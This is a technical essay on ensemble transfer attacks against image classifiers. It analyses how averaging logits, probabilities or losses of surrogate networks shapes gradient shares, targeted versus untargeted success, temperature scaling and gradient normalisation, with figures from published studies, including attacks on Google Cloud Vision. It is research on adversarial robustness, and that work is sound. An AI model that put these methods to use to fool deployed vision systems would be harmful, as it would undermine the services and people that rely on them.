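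A rough estimate of the effect on the pixels can be made by assuming that the two surrogates' contributions have lengths in these ratios, which requires their logits to be about equally sensitive to the pixels. The estimate also assumes that their gradient entries behave like independent draws from normal distributions centred on zero, which fits the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured. Under logit fusion, the first sign step then moves about 75% of the pixel values in the direction that raises surrogate 1's loss, compared with about 53% under probability fusion and about 52% under loss fusion. Random signs would achieve 50%, so the first step of loss fusion attacks almost only surrogate 2.

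This could reduce transfer if the neglected surrogate depends on parts of the image that the others don't use. Zhang and colleagues mapped which regions of one bird photograph most influenced several classifiers. Most relied mainly on the head, but MobileNet relied more on the body and ViT on the background. A single photograph is weak evidence, but it illustrates what an attack could miss by concentrating on one network.

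The imbalance changes as the surrogates begin to fail. The table gives the ratio of surrogate 1's true-class entry to surrogate 2's at the start and at two possible later points.

| Method | Start: A at 0.98 and 0.665 | One fooled: A at 0.6 and 0.01 | Both fooled: A at 0.05 and 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit fusion | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Probability fusion | 1 : 11 | 24 : 1 | 4.8 : 1 |
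| Loss fusion | 1 : 16 | 1 : 2.5 | about 1 : 1 |

Loss fusion ends up with nearly equal signals from the surrogates, so its disadvantage against logit fusion is mostly in the early steps. But in an attack of 10 equal steps, three early steps devoted mainly to surrogate 2 account for 30% of the total movement. With the usual decay factor of 1, momentum also carries the early gradients forward undiminished.

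In the middle of the attack, however, probability fusion concentrates on the surrogate that still classifies the input correctly. If that stage mattered most, probability fusion should transfer best. It came second in both untargeted comparisons, so either the early neglect still reduces transfer at the end of the attack or something else favours logits.

The ratios also explain why probability fusion and loss fusion are close. The ratio under probability fusion is the ratio under loss fusion multiplied by $p_1[y]/p_2[y]$. While every surrogate gives the true class a probability above one half, that factor lies between 0.5 and 2, so the two methods should behave similarly at first and diverge later. In Dong and colleagues' results, probability fusion led loss fusion by about half a point with a single step and by nearly 3 points with ten steps and momentum.

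If neglect is the cause, loss fusion should also fool its own surrogates less often than logit fusion does. Dong and colleagues' white-box results fit this. After one step, logit fusion had fooled the surrogate ensemble on 55.6% of images on average, and loss fusion on 50.2%. After ten steps without momentum, loss fusion still failed on 4.5% of images and logit fusion on less than 0.4%. These rates are for the ensemble as a whole, though, and they would favour logit fusion if the ensemble's answer was computed by averaging the surrogates' logits.

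Even with equal residuals, the surrogates' gradients still point in different directions. Xiong and colleagues say this limits all three fusion methods. Their correction, starting from averaged logits, raised average success on held-out models from 84.1% to 93.6% with MI-FGSM. It used nine times as many gradient computations, but giving the ordinary logit attack more steps did not bring it to the same success rate. Their account explains why logit fusion falls short of what is possible, but not why it beats the other two methods, an advantage they took as already confirmed.

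### A reward for agreeing on the wrong class

The other explanation starts from the disagreement term, $\log Z$, that separates the fused loss from the average loss. Writing $D = -\log Z$ turns it into a quantity that is never negative:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = L_{\text{loss}} - D, \qquad D = -\log \sum_c \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k[c]^{\,w_k}$$

For two equally weighted surrogates, $D$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how little two probability distributions overlap.

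$D$ is also the average distance from the fused prediction to each surrogate's own prediction:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_k), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_k) = \sum_c q[c] \log \frac{q[c]}{p_k[c]}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The geometric mean gives $\sum_k w_k \log p_k[c] = \log q[c] - D$, and this form follows from substituting the right side for the left, because everything except $D$ then cancels. In the running example, the two divergences are 0.070 and 0.167, and their average matches the gap of 0.118 between the two losses.

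*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents the same identity as a reason to build prediction ensembles whose members differ, because disagreement lowers the ensemble's loss if everything else stays the same. An untargeted attacker wants a high loss, so disagreement works against the attack. The survey also notes that making the members more diverse usually changes the other terms. Likewise, a perturbation that reduces $D$ will generally also change the average loss.

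Averaging probabilities does not produce the same reward. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the gap between the loss of the averaged probabilities and the average loss depends on the label. In an untargeted attack, that gap depends only on the probabilities the surrogates give the true class, not on which wrong classes receive the rest. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) states the KL formula for ensembles in general terms, but the formula does not hold for averaged probabilities. In the running example, it gives a gap of 0.158, but the true gap is about 0.02.

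Suppose an attack on two equally weighted surrogates has two possible outcomes. In either case, each surrogate gives the true class A a probability of 0.02. In the first outcome, both surrogates give class B a probability of 0.97. In the second, one gives B 0.97 and the other gives class C 0.97.

| Loss the attacker is raising | Both choose B | One chooses B, the other C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit fusion | 3.91 | 2.38 |
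| Probability fusion | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Loss fusion | 3.91 | 3.91 |

Both images fool both surrogates equally well, but only logit fusion gives the first a better score. This could help transfer, although the identity alone does not prove it. An image that different networks misclassify in different ways may exploit quirks of those networks that the hidden model does not share.

Zhang and colleagues make the related claim that under logit and probability fusion, each surrogate's gradient carries information from the other models, which helps transfer. This is right for logit fusion, because the residual contains the fused probability of every class. Under probability fusion, the other surrogates affect a model's residual only through its effective weight, which is a single number, so they cannot influence which wrong class the residual favours.

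An untargeted attack needs only a wrong answer, so any part of the perturbation that brings the surrogates into agreement may be wasted. In Liu and colleagues' targeted tests, wrong labels transferred poorly from single networks, but those labels were far in meaning from the true ones. The result may not apply to untargeted attacks, which usually drift towards similar classes that several networks may confuse in the same way.

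### Two effects of one term

Equal shares and agreement are harder to separate than they look, because both come from $D$. Subtracting the residual for loss fusion from the residual for logit fusion leaves

$$r_k^{\text{logit}} - r_k^{\text{loss}} = w_k\,(q - p_k)$$

which is exactly what the term $-D$ contributes. It pulls every surrogate's error signal towards the one that the fused prediction would give.

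This pull equalises the signals at the true class and makes them point the same way at the wrong classes. In the running example, an attack on the summed losses pushes B up 7.4 times as hard as C in surrogate 1 but 2.7 times as hard in surrogate 2. Under logit fusion, the ratio is 4.5 in both surrogates.

The success rates don't distinguish between these effects, because each should put logit fusion ahead from the first step. The sequential attack that beat plain logit fusion in Zhang and colleagues' tests does not reward agreement on the same wrong class, so such agreement is not necessary for good transfer. This is a hint in favour of equal shares, but it would be stronger if we knew that their code gave each surrogate's gradient the same norm.

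An untargeted attack with a margin loss would give a cleaner test. The attacker could compute one margin from the averaged logits or a separate margin for each surrogate. Before any cap takes effect, both versions give the surrogates residuals of equal length. The only difference is that the first raises one shared wrong class, while the second raises each surrogate's own runner-up. If averaged logits still did better, that would be evidence that agreement on a wrong class helps. If they didn't, the advantage seen with cross-entropy would more likely come from equal shares among the surrogates. Cai and colleagues compared the two versions only in a targeted attack.

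The reverse test would keep cross-entropy and sum the losses, but divide each surrogate's gradient by its own norm before adding it, so that every surrogate contributes equally and agreement isn't rewarded. If this matched logit fusion, the surrogates' shares alone would explain the lead. It would also help to sort the images by how much the surrogates differ in confidence, because the first-step ratios become equal when all the surrogates give the true class the same probability. If logit fusion still led on images where those probabilities match, the lead would have to come from the wrong classes.

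## How aiming at a chosen label changes the comparison

A targeted attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it, which makes disagreement between surrogates a problem for logit fusion. With cross-entropy, the fused loss equals the average loss minus $D$, which measures how far the surrogates' predictions differ. An untargeted attacker therefore gains by making $D$ small, but a targeted attacker gains by making it large. Driving the surrogates' predictions apart can thus produce a low fused loss while one surrogate still classifies the image correctly. This incentive disappears once every surrogate confidently gives the chosen label, because the fused loss cannot fall below zero and $D$ therefore cannot exceed the average loss.

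### One surrogate can make up for another

Suppose two equally weighted surrogates, partway through a targeted attack, output logits (0, 8, 0) and (4, 0, 0) for the true, chosen and other classes. Surrogate 1 then gives the chosen label a probability of 0.999, but surrogate 2 still gives the true class 0.96.

The averaged logits are (2, 4, 0), which give the chosen label a probability of 0.87 and a fused loss of 0.14. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the chosen label 0.51, for a loss of 0.68. Averaging the two losses gives 2.02, so only loss fusion still shows a clear failure.

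The table shows what each objective gains if the attack raises the chosen label's logit by 4 in one surrogate or the other.

| Method | Loss now | After raising it in surrogate 1, from 8 to 12 | After raising it in surrogate 2, from 0 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit fusion | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability fusion | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Loss fusion | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.35 |

Raising the chosen label's logit in surrogate 2 would bring that label level with the true class there, while raising it in surrogate 1 would achieve nothing new. Logit fusion nevertheless gives both changes equal weight.

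The low fused loss does not by itself stop or slow an attack such as MI-FGSM, which discards the gradient's overall size. Half of the error signal still goes to surrogate 2. The other half goes to a surrogate that the image has already fooled, and it may conflict with the changes needed to fool surrogate 2.

*Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with five two-class surrogates. Their logits for the chosen label are 20, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and each has a logit of 3 for the true label. Four of the five still predict the true label, but the average logit is 5 for the chosen label and 3 for the true label, so the fused probability of the chosen label is 0.88. On the same numbers, the loss would be 0.13 with logit fusion, 1.12 with probability fusion and 1.54 with loss fusion.

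Gao and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They ran 20-step cross-entropy attacks on five fused networks at a time, held out a sixth network, and checked each surrogate separately as well as the fused ensemble. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, averaged over the six choices of held-out model.

| Attack | Fused ensemble | Surrogates checked one by one | Held-out model |
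| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated sign method | 99.4 | 80.7 | 6.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.6 | 84.0 | 11.2 |
| Random resizing and padding (DI-FGSM) | 88.7 | 74.4 | 23.2 |
| Larger, patch-wise steps (PI-FGSM) | 99.3 | 93.9 | 41.4 |
| The same with softened logits (PI-FGSM++) | 99.5 | 95.8 | 45.9 |

The iterated sign method nearly always fooled the average, but about one image in five did not fool a typical surrogate. Logit fusion can therefore hide failures on individual surrogates in practice. However, Gao and colleagues did not try the other fusion methods, and larger steps removed most of the gap even with averaged logits. Fooling every surrogate also does not guarantee transfer. DI-FGSM fooled fewer individual surrogates than the iterated sign method, but it transferred more than three times as often. Cai and colleagues likewise say that attacks on summed losses often fool all the surrogates,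 but that this does not guarantee success on an unseen model.

### Which surrogates get the signal

When the attacker chooses the label, loss fusion no longer gives little weight to confident surrogates. At the start of the attack, nearly every surrogate gives the chosen label a probability close to zero, so the gradient of its loss with respect to that label's logit is close to its maximum size.

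In the running example with C as the chosen label, loss fusion and logit fusion start almost identically. Loss fusion starts with entries of 0.499 and 0.455 for the two surrogates, and logit fusion starts with 0.492 for both.

In probability fusion, by contrast, the signals are proportional to $w_k\,p_k[y^\star](1 - p_k[y^\star])$, which is roughly $w_k\,p_k[y^\star]$ when the probabilities are tiny. In the running example, surrogate 2's signal starts out 34 times as large as surrogate 1's. The imbalance can be much greater with 1,000 classes. In a test by Cai and colleagues, the preset target labels in a widely used set of test images had an average probability of about 0.000009 before the attack. If one surrogate gives the label a probability of one in 10,000 and another gives it one in 10 million, the first gets about 1,000 times the signal. The attack then starts on the surrogate that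 gives the chosen label the highest probability, and may barely affect the others.

The imbalance can persist after that surrogate predicts the chosen label. Suppose the logits for the true, chosen and other labels are (0, 3, 0) on surrogate 1 and (8, 0, 0) on surrogate 2. The chosen label then has a probability of 0.909 on surrogate 1 and 0.0003 on surrogate 2.

| Method | Signal to surrogate 1 (fooled) | Signal to surrogate 2 (not fooled) | Ratio |
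| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit fusion | 0.463 | 0.463 | 1 : 1 |
| Probability fusion | 0.091 | 0.0004 | about 250 : 1 |
| Loss fusion | 0.045 | 0.500 | 1 : 11 |

Probability fusion gives very little weight to surrogate 2, the one further from predicting the chosen label. It favours surrogate 2 only when surrogate 1's probability for that label is closer to 1 than surrogate 2's is to 0. The earlier logits of (0, 8, 0) and (4, 0, 0) meet this condition, and probability fusion then favours surrogate 2 by 26 to 1.

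With equal weights, the pattern for cross-entropy is as follows.

| Method | Untargeted: which surrogates get the larger signal | Targeted: which surrogates get the larger signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit fusion | None | None |
| Probability fusion | At first, those least sure of the true class; later, usually those not yet fooled | At first, those most inclined to the chosen label; later, those not yet fooled, but only once the others are nearly certain |
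| Loss fusion | Those already fooled or closest to it | Those furthest from giving the chosen label |

Logit fusion pulls every surrogate's signal towards the same value in both targeted and untargeted attacks, but it has opposite effects on the surrogates that are not yet fooled. It gives them more weight in an untargeted attack, where summing losses gives them little. In a targeted attack, it reduces their weight, because summing losses concentrates on them.

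### Does the goal explain the conflicting rankings?

This reversal may explain the published results. The two comparisons in which averaging logits did better used untargeted attacks, while the one by Cai and colleagues, in which averaging losses did better, used targeted attacks. This is the pattern expected from the residuals.

The main problem with this explanation is that the reversal comes from cross-entropy, while Cai and colleagues used a capped margin loss for logit and loss fusion. A margin loss has the same form whether or not the attack aims at a chosen label, so aiming at one gives no new reason to prefer averaging losses.

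The cap on the margin loss could itself favour loss fusion. Suppose the second class is the chosen label and the two surrogates give logits of (0, 8, 0) and (4, 0, 0). The chosen label leads the best other class by 8 in surrogate 1, trails it by 4 in surrogate 2, and leads by 2 in the averaged logits. With a cap of 0, logit fusion would have no gradient left, although surrogate 2 still predicts the correct class. Loss fusion would push only surrogate 2. With a cap of 5, logit fusion would keep pushing both surrogates equally, while loss fusion would still push only surrogate 2. The same could happen in an untargeted margin attack, so the cap, rather than the targeted goal, might explain an advantage for loss fusion.

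The result that favoured averaging losses was close to a tie, so there may also be little to explain. Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that failing to fool some surrogates is only part of what limits targeted transfer.

Averaging logits in targeted attacks also has weak support. Gao and colleagues justify it by citing a comparison by Dong and colleagues, which was untargeted. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* also uses their strategy for its targeted experiments. A direct test would run all three methods in both targeted and untargeted attacks, with the same surrogates, images and cross-entropy loss. If the goal matters as the residuals suggest, logit fusion's lead over loss fusion should shrink or reverse in the targeted attacks, and probability fusion should perform worst.

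### Maximising the chosen label's logit

Many targeted attacks no longer use ordinary cross-entropy, and one popular replacement removes the choice between logits and losses altogether. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, drop the softmax and simply maximise the chosen label's logit. For one surrogate, the loss is $-z[y^\star]$. For an ensemble, averaging the logits first or the losses afterwards gives the same number:

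$$-\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k\Big)[y^\star] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\big(-z_k[y^\star]\big)$$

The equality holds for every image, so the gradients are equal too, and the two attacks take identical steps if everything else is the same. Each surrogate's residual is $-w_k$ at the chosen label and zero elsewhere. Probability fusion has no counterpart here because the loss uses no probabilities.

The same equivalence holds for any loss that is linear in the logits, such as the true class's logit minus the chosen label's. It fails for the usual margin loss because the wrong class with the highest logit can differ between surrogates, and can also differ from the wrong class with the highest average logit.

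With the target-logit loss, a high target logit in one surrogate can still make up for a low one in another. For logits of (0, 8, 0) and (4, 0, 0), raising either surrogate's target logit by 4 lowers the loss equally, as it does in logit fusion with cross-entropy. Adding 5 to all of a surrogate's logits lowers that surrogate's loss by 5, even though this has no effect on any prediction.

Even so, it transfers well. Zhao and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy on 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 16. Every attack used momentum, gradient smoothing, and random resizing and padding. The table gives success rates in percent.

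| Test | Cross-entropy | Target logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 20 steps | 26.9 | 29.3 |
| Same, 300 steps | 42.6 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble containing relatives of the held-out model, 20 steps | 51.6 | 57.8 |
| Same, 100 steps | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| Chosen label originally ranked 2nd | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| Chosen label originally ranked 1,000th | 25.1 | 52.8 |
| Google Cloud Vision, targeted success, 100 images | 7 | 18 |
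| Same images, untargeted success | 51 | 51 |

With a single surrogate, the two losses look similar after 20 steps, but the target-logit loss is 30 points ahead after 300. A comparison of fusion methods in a targeted attack could similarly miss a real difference if it stopped after the 10 steps customary for untargeted attacks.

The choice of surrogates also matters. After 100 steps, the two losses scored almost the same when the ensemble included relatives of the held-out model, but the target-logit loss did much better when no surrogate shared the held-out model's architecture. In another test, attacking four ResNets with the target-logit loss gave targeted success rates of 99.4% on DenseNet-121 and 97.7% on VGG-16, compared with 75.9% and 72.5% for ResNet-50 alone. Averaging either logits or losses could have produced the ensemble's high rates.

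The Google results show the effect of the attack's goal most directly. The two sets of images caused errors equally often, but those made with the target-logit loss produced the chosen label more than twice as often. Attacks with the same untargeted success rate can therefore differ greatly in targeted success. However, this comparison was between loss functions, not ways of combining surrogates.

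### Why the softmax gets in the way

Zhao and colleagues attribute their result to the shrinking gradient of cross-entropy. As the attack succeeds on the surrogate, the residual at the chosen label approaches zero with cross-entropy but stays at −1 with the target-logit loss.

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) crafted 50 adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tracked the gap between the chosen label's logit and those of its rivals. Under cross-entropy, the gap grew quickly and then stalled, while the leading logits began to fall together. Under the target-logit loss, the gap kept growing, although the rivals' logits rose too. A larger gap on the surrogate plausibly makes a hidden model with a different decision boundary more likely to assign the chosen label.

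A small gradient cannot be the only cause of the stall, because the sign update ignores the gradient's size and the momentum formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper divides each gradient by its norm.

The direction of the push also differs. Cross-entropy divides its downward push among the other classes in proportion to their probabilities. If two of them are 10 and 13 logits below the chosen label, the nearer one gets about 20 times as much of the push. The attack may therefore spend its later steps mostly lowering the logit of the surrogate's second-ranked class, which need not be the chosen label's strongest competitor in the hidden model.

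Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy but divided the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. At $T = 5$, the nearer rival in this example would get only 1.8 times as much of the push as the other. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 as the target and 300 steps, the success rate rose from 42.7% at $T = 1$ to 77.8% at $T = 5$, compared with 71.8% for the target-logit loss. At $T = 100$ it was 72.3%, close to the target-logit result. This fits their derivation, in which cross-entropy approaches a scaled-down target-logit loss as $T$ grows.

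The derivation has a further consequence for ensembles. Suppose the attacker divides every surrogate's logits by the same $T$. As $T$ grows, every surrogate's probabilities approach $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes. The effective weights in probability fusion then approach $w_k$, and under all three methods the residual approaches

$$r_k \approx \frac{w_k}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} - e_{y^\star}\Big)$$

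where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The three methods therefore become the same attack in the limit, apart from the overall size of the gradient.

Much of the difference disappears well before that. With logits of (0, 3, 0) and (8, 0, 0), probability fusion favoured the fooled surrogate by about 250 to 1, and loss fusion favoured the other by 11 to 1. At $T = 5$ these ratios fall to about 2 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. The choice of fusion method therefore matters less to an attacker who uses a moderate temperature.

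Gao and colleagues had already applied a temperature to averaged logits, hoping that a larger penalty would help with surrogates not yet fooled. In their two-class example, a temperature of 10 lowers the fused probability from 0.88 to 0.55. But with only two classes, temperature changes the length of the residual and not its direction, so it would not affect a sign update. With 1,000 classes, it can also change how the residual is divided among the non-target classes, but every surrogate still receives the same residual. The improvement they measured on held-out models was modest, from 41.4% to 45.9%. At the ordinary step size, temperature did not seem to improve transfer.

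### Later work on targeted losses

Weng and colleagues also tested ensembles, using four networks with different architectures. They held out each network in turn and attacked the other three together, weighting them equally. Ordinary cross-entropy transferred poorly. Cross-entropy at $T = 5$ beat the target-logit loss, as did a version that divides the logits at each step by the gap between the top two. On Google Cloud Vision, however, the target-logit loss and $T = 5$ performed about equally, at 16% and 15% of 100 images.

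Weng and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Zhao and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy did better than the target-logit loss when the chosen label was already the runner-up. Weng and colleagues repeated the test and got almost the same scores for the target-logit loss, but only 77.4% instead of 89.9% for cross-entropy, which therefore lost even in the easiest case. Cross-entropy scores seem to depend heavily on details of the attack, which is another reason to be careful with fusion comparisons that use it.

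The best temperature varies by surrogate. A value of 5 worked well for ResNet-50, while VGG-16 needed a higher one. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, treats this as a practical weakness because the attacker has to find the right setting for each new surrogate. The paper normalises the logits instead and reports higher targeted success than with the target-logit loss.

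Because the target logit has no upper limit, maximizing it can interfere with an attack's second objective. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a term that rewards similarity between the features of the whole image and those of a part of it. The term helped less with the target-logit loss than the team had hoped, which they attribute to the logit growing indefinitely while the similarity score is bounded.

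*Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes a proposal to suppress other high-confidence labels as well as the original one. The target-logit loss does not directly push down any of these rivals, so suppressing them could improve on it. The choice of fusion would also matter again if the attack selects rivals by their scores, because the highest-scoring rivals in the averaged logits may differ from those in the individual surrogates.

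## What differences in logit and gradient scale do

A surrogate can dominate an ensemble attack because its logits or gradients are larger. Its contribution to the combined gradient is its residual backpropagated through its Jacobian, and ordinary training does not equalize the size of either across models. With the target-logit loss, equally weighted surrogates all have the same residual, so doubling one surrogate's logits doubles its contribution. With cross-entropy, doubling the logits also changes the residual.

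Surrogates can differ in logit scale, Jacobian size and saturation. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 2 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but makes the model more confident and doubles every entry of its Jacobian, so logit scale affects both saturation and Jacobian size. But two models can output identical logits for an image and still have Jacobians of different sizes, because one model's logits change more when the pixels change.

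Logit scale varies between ordinary networks. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* plotted the standard deviation of the logits on 1,000 images and found it was higher for some convolutional networks than for others. A defender can also change the scale on purpose. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes dividing a model's logits by a number far below 1 at test time, which makes the model overconfident and can disrupt an attacker's search.

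Logit scale matters even with one surrogate. When Weng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the logits, the success rate of targeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell from 42.7% to 19.5%.

### Measurements of gradient size

The best evidence for a systematic difference comes from comparing adversarially trained models with undefended ones. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) computed the squared $L_2$ norm of the loss gradient on the CIFAR-10 test images and found that it was much larger for undefended models. Within each model, the norm was also much smaller on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones, as expected from saturation.

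These measurements combine the residual and the Jacobian, but the misclassified images help separate them. A model that misclassifies an image gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so the true-class entry of its residual is between 0.5 and 1. That entry can differ between two such models by a factor of at most 2, or 4 after squaring. A much larger gap in the measurements would have to come mainly from the Jacobians.

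Gradient scale can differ even between similar networks. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with a penalty that controlled the size of the true class's derivatives with respect to the pixels. Attack success rose with the size of these derivatives. The networks with the largest gradients may therefore be both the easiest to fool and the ones that dominate a plain sum. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) treats this as a weakness of defensive ensembles and trains the members together to prevent attacks that succeed by fooling only the few with the largest gradients.

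If the CIFAR-10 result also holds for ImageNet networks, the weights in Dong and colleagues' competition entry may not show how much each model contributed. The ensemble-trained models had the same weights as the ordinary ones but probably contributed less. The adversarially trained Inception v3, with a quarter of the usual weight, may have contributed very little.

A surrogate with small gradients can still be useful. *Normalized Logit Calibration* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained on very small perturbations. With the same basic attack, images crafted on the ordinary network had an average targeted success rate of 5.7% on five transformers, compared with 29.1% for images crafted on the adversarially trained one. If the adversarially trained network also has smaller gradients, a plain sum would give less weight to the more useful surrogate.

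There is less evidence on transformers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* cites earlier work claiming that relatively small gradients during backpropagation in vision transformers hurt transfer. It therefore rescales gradients inside the networks, enlarging those in the middle layers of convolutional networks and shrinking the below-average channels of transformers. This does not show whether a transformer's gradient at the pixels is usually smaller than a convolutional network's. There seems to be no published side-by-side measurement for the surrogates used in ensemble attacks.

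### Halving one surrogate's logits

Suppose we halve surrogate 1's logits in the running example, from (6, 2, 0) to (3, 1, 0). It still ranks A first, B second and C third, but its probability for A falls from 0.980 to 0.844. Surrogate 2's logits stay at (2, 1, 0), and its probability for A stays at 0.665.

To isolate the effect of scale, assume the two Jacobians were equal in size before the change, so surrogate 1's is half as large afterwards. The estimates below multiply each surrogate's true-class entry by the relative size of its Jacobian and ignore the other classes.

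- Under logit fusion, the averaged logits are now (2.5, 1, 0), and both surrogates have a true-class entry of 0.117. Surrogate 1's smaller Jacobian halves its contribution, so the shares go from 1:1 to 1:2.
- Under probability fusion, the signals are proportional to $p_k[y](1 - p_k[y])$, which is now 0.132 for surrogate 1 and 0.223 for surrogate 2. Halving the first gives 0.066, so the shares go from about 1:11 to 1:3.4.
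- Under loss fusion, the signals are proportional to $1 - p_k[y]$, which is 0.156 and 0.335. Halving the first gives 0.078, so the shares go from about 1:16 to 1:4.3.

Logit scale thus implicitly weights the surrogates. Halving surrogate 1's logit scale lowers its share when logits are averaged, but raises it when probabilities or losses are averaged, because the larger residual outweighs the smaller Jacobian. The table repeats the calculation for other scales, listing surrogate 1's share first.

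| Surrogate 1's logits | Logit fusion | Probability fusion | Loss fusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubled: (12, 4, 0) | 2 : 1 | 1 : 330 | 1 : 490 |
| Original: (6, 2, 0) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 11 | 1 : 16 |
| Halved: (3, 1, 0) | 1 : 2 | 1 : 3.4 | 1 : 4.3 |
| One-eighth: (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 1 : 8 | 1 : 7.1 | 1 : 5.2 |

A surrogate with a very large logit scale therefore dominates the attack when logits are averaged, but has almost no influence at the start of an untargeted attack when probabilities or losses are averaged.

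Under the last two methods, shrinking a surrogate's logits raises its share only up to a point. With two classes, a surrogate's contribution under loss fusion is proportional to $s\,(1 - p_k[y])$, where $s$ is its logit scale. This is largest when the surrogate gives the true class a probability of about 0.78. Under probability fusion, the peak is at about 0.82. Reducing the scale raises a surrogate's share while its probability is above the peak and lowers its share once the probability is below the peak.

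In a targeted attack, loss fusion responds to scale much as logit fusion does. When C is the chosen label, surrogate 1's residual is near its maximum at either scale, so halving its logits changes the shares from 1.1:1 to 1:1.9. Under probability fusion, halving them still increases surrogate 1's share, from 1:34 to 1:4.1.

### Rescaling the logits

An attacker can counter a mismatch in logit scale by dividing each surrogate's logits by its own temperature $T_k$. Under logit fusion, this is only another way of choosing the weights:

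$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \frac{z_k}{T_k} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w'_k\, z_k, \qquad \frac{1}{T} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{T_k}, \qquad w'_k = \frac{T\,w_k}{T_k}$$

The new weights $w'_k$ sum to 1, and $T$ is an ordinary temperature on the averaged logits. Under probability and loss fusion, giving each surrogate its own temperature does more than reweight it, because the temperature also changes how saturated the surrogate is.

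Under logit fusion, a common temperature for all surrogates cannot correct a mismatch in scale, because it scales every contribution equally. Dividing by it before or after averaging gives the same result. For prediction, the order matters little even with other kinds of averaging. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found almost identical calibration whether a common temperature was applied to each model's logits or to the ensemble's log-probabilities.

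The attacker can fit the separate temperatures once on labelled validation images, or instead standardise each image's logits by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Only the division changes the probabilities. Neither option needs an extra backward pass.

In the running example, the standard deviations are 2.49 and 0.82. After standardisation, the surrogates give A probabilities of 0.774 and 0.725, so they are about equally confident. But if their original Jacobians were equal, the shares would be 1:3.1 under logit fusion, 1:3.5 under probability fusion and 1:3.7 under loss fusion. The three methods nearly agree, but surrogate 2 dominates because standardising divides surrogate 1's Jacobian by the larger standard deviation. Standardising would bring the shares close to equal only if surrogate 1's Jacobian had been larger in the same proportion as its logits.

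*Normalized Logit Calibration* tested standardisation in targeted attacks with one surrogate at a time. The table gives average success rates in percent on 16 networks for three of the surrogates.

| Loss | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target logit | 34.8 | 55.7 | 24.2 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 5 | 37.3 | 58.8 | 25.5 |
| Cross-entropy, standardised logits | 36.3 | 57.0 | 25.3 |
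| Cross-entropy, the paper's own calibration | 37.8 | 60.6 | 26.1 |

Standardising the logits worked better than the target-logit loss but worse than a fixed temperature. According to the paper, this is because the standard deviation grows as the attack raises the chosen label's logit, so dividing by it smooths the logits too much.

Its own calibration, which did best, would not equalise the logit scales of the surrogates in an ensemble. It takes the difference between the largest logit and the mean, divides this by both the standard deviation and a constant, and then divides the logits by the result. Doubling every logit doubles both the difference and the standard deviation, so the divisor stays the same and the calibrated logits are still twice as large. A calibration can therefore improve transfer from one surrogate without reducing the scale mismatch between several.

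Removing scale more thoroughly can also make attacks less successful. Weng and colleagues tried a loss based only on the angle between the image's features and the chosen label's weights in the last layer. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it succeeded on 77.2% of images, against 71.8% for the target-logit loss. But from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, it succeeded on only 0.5%, against 11.6%.

### Normalising each surrogate's gradient

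Dividing each surrogate's gradient by its own norm before summing addresses all three kinds of mismatch. Write $G_k = J_k(x)^{\top} r_k$ for surrogate $k$'s contribution under whichever fusion method the attacker uses. The attacker computes each $G_k$ separately, divides it by its norm, applies the weights and adds the results:

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \frac{G_k}{\lVert G_k \rVert_1}$$

MI-FGSM then uses $G$ as its gradient. Its usual division by the norm of the combined gradient comes too late to change the shares.

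The $L_1$ norm suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Moving every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in its best direction changes a surrogate's loss by about $\alpha$ times the gradient's $L_1$ norm. Dividing by that norm therefore measures progress on each surrogate relative to the most that such a step could achieve.

Running a separate backward pass for each surrogate adds little arithmetic, because the surrogates share only the image and a joint pass already goes through each network once. Logit fusion needs every surrogate's logits before any backward pass can start, so the attacker must either keep all the intermediate results in memory or run the surrogates forward again.

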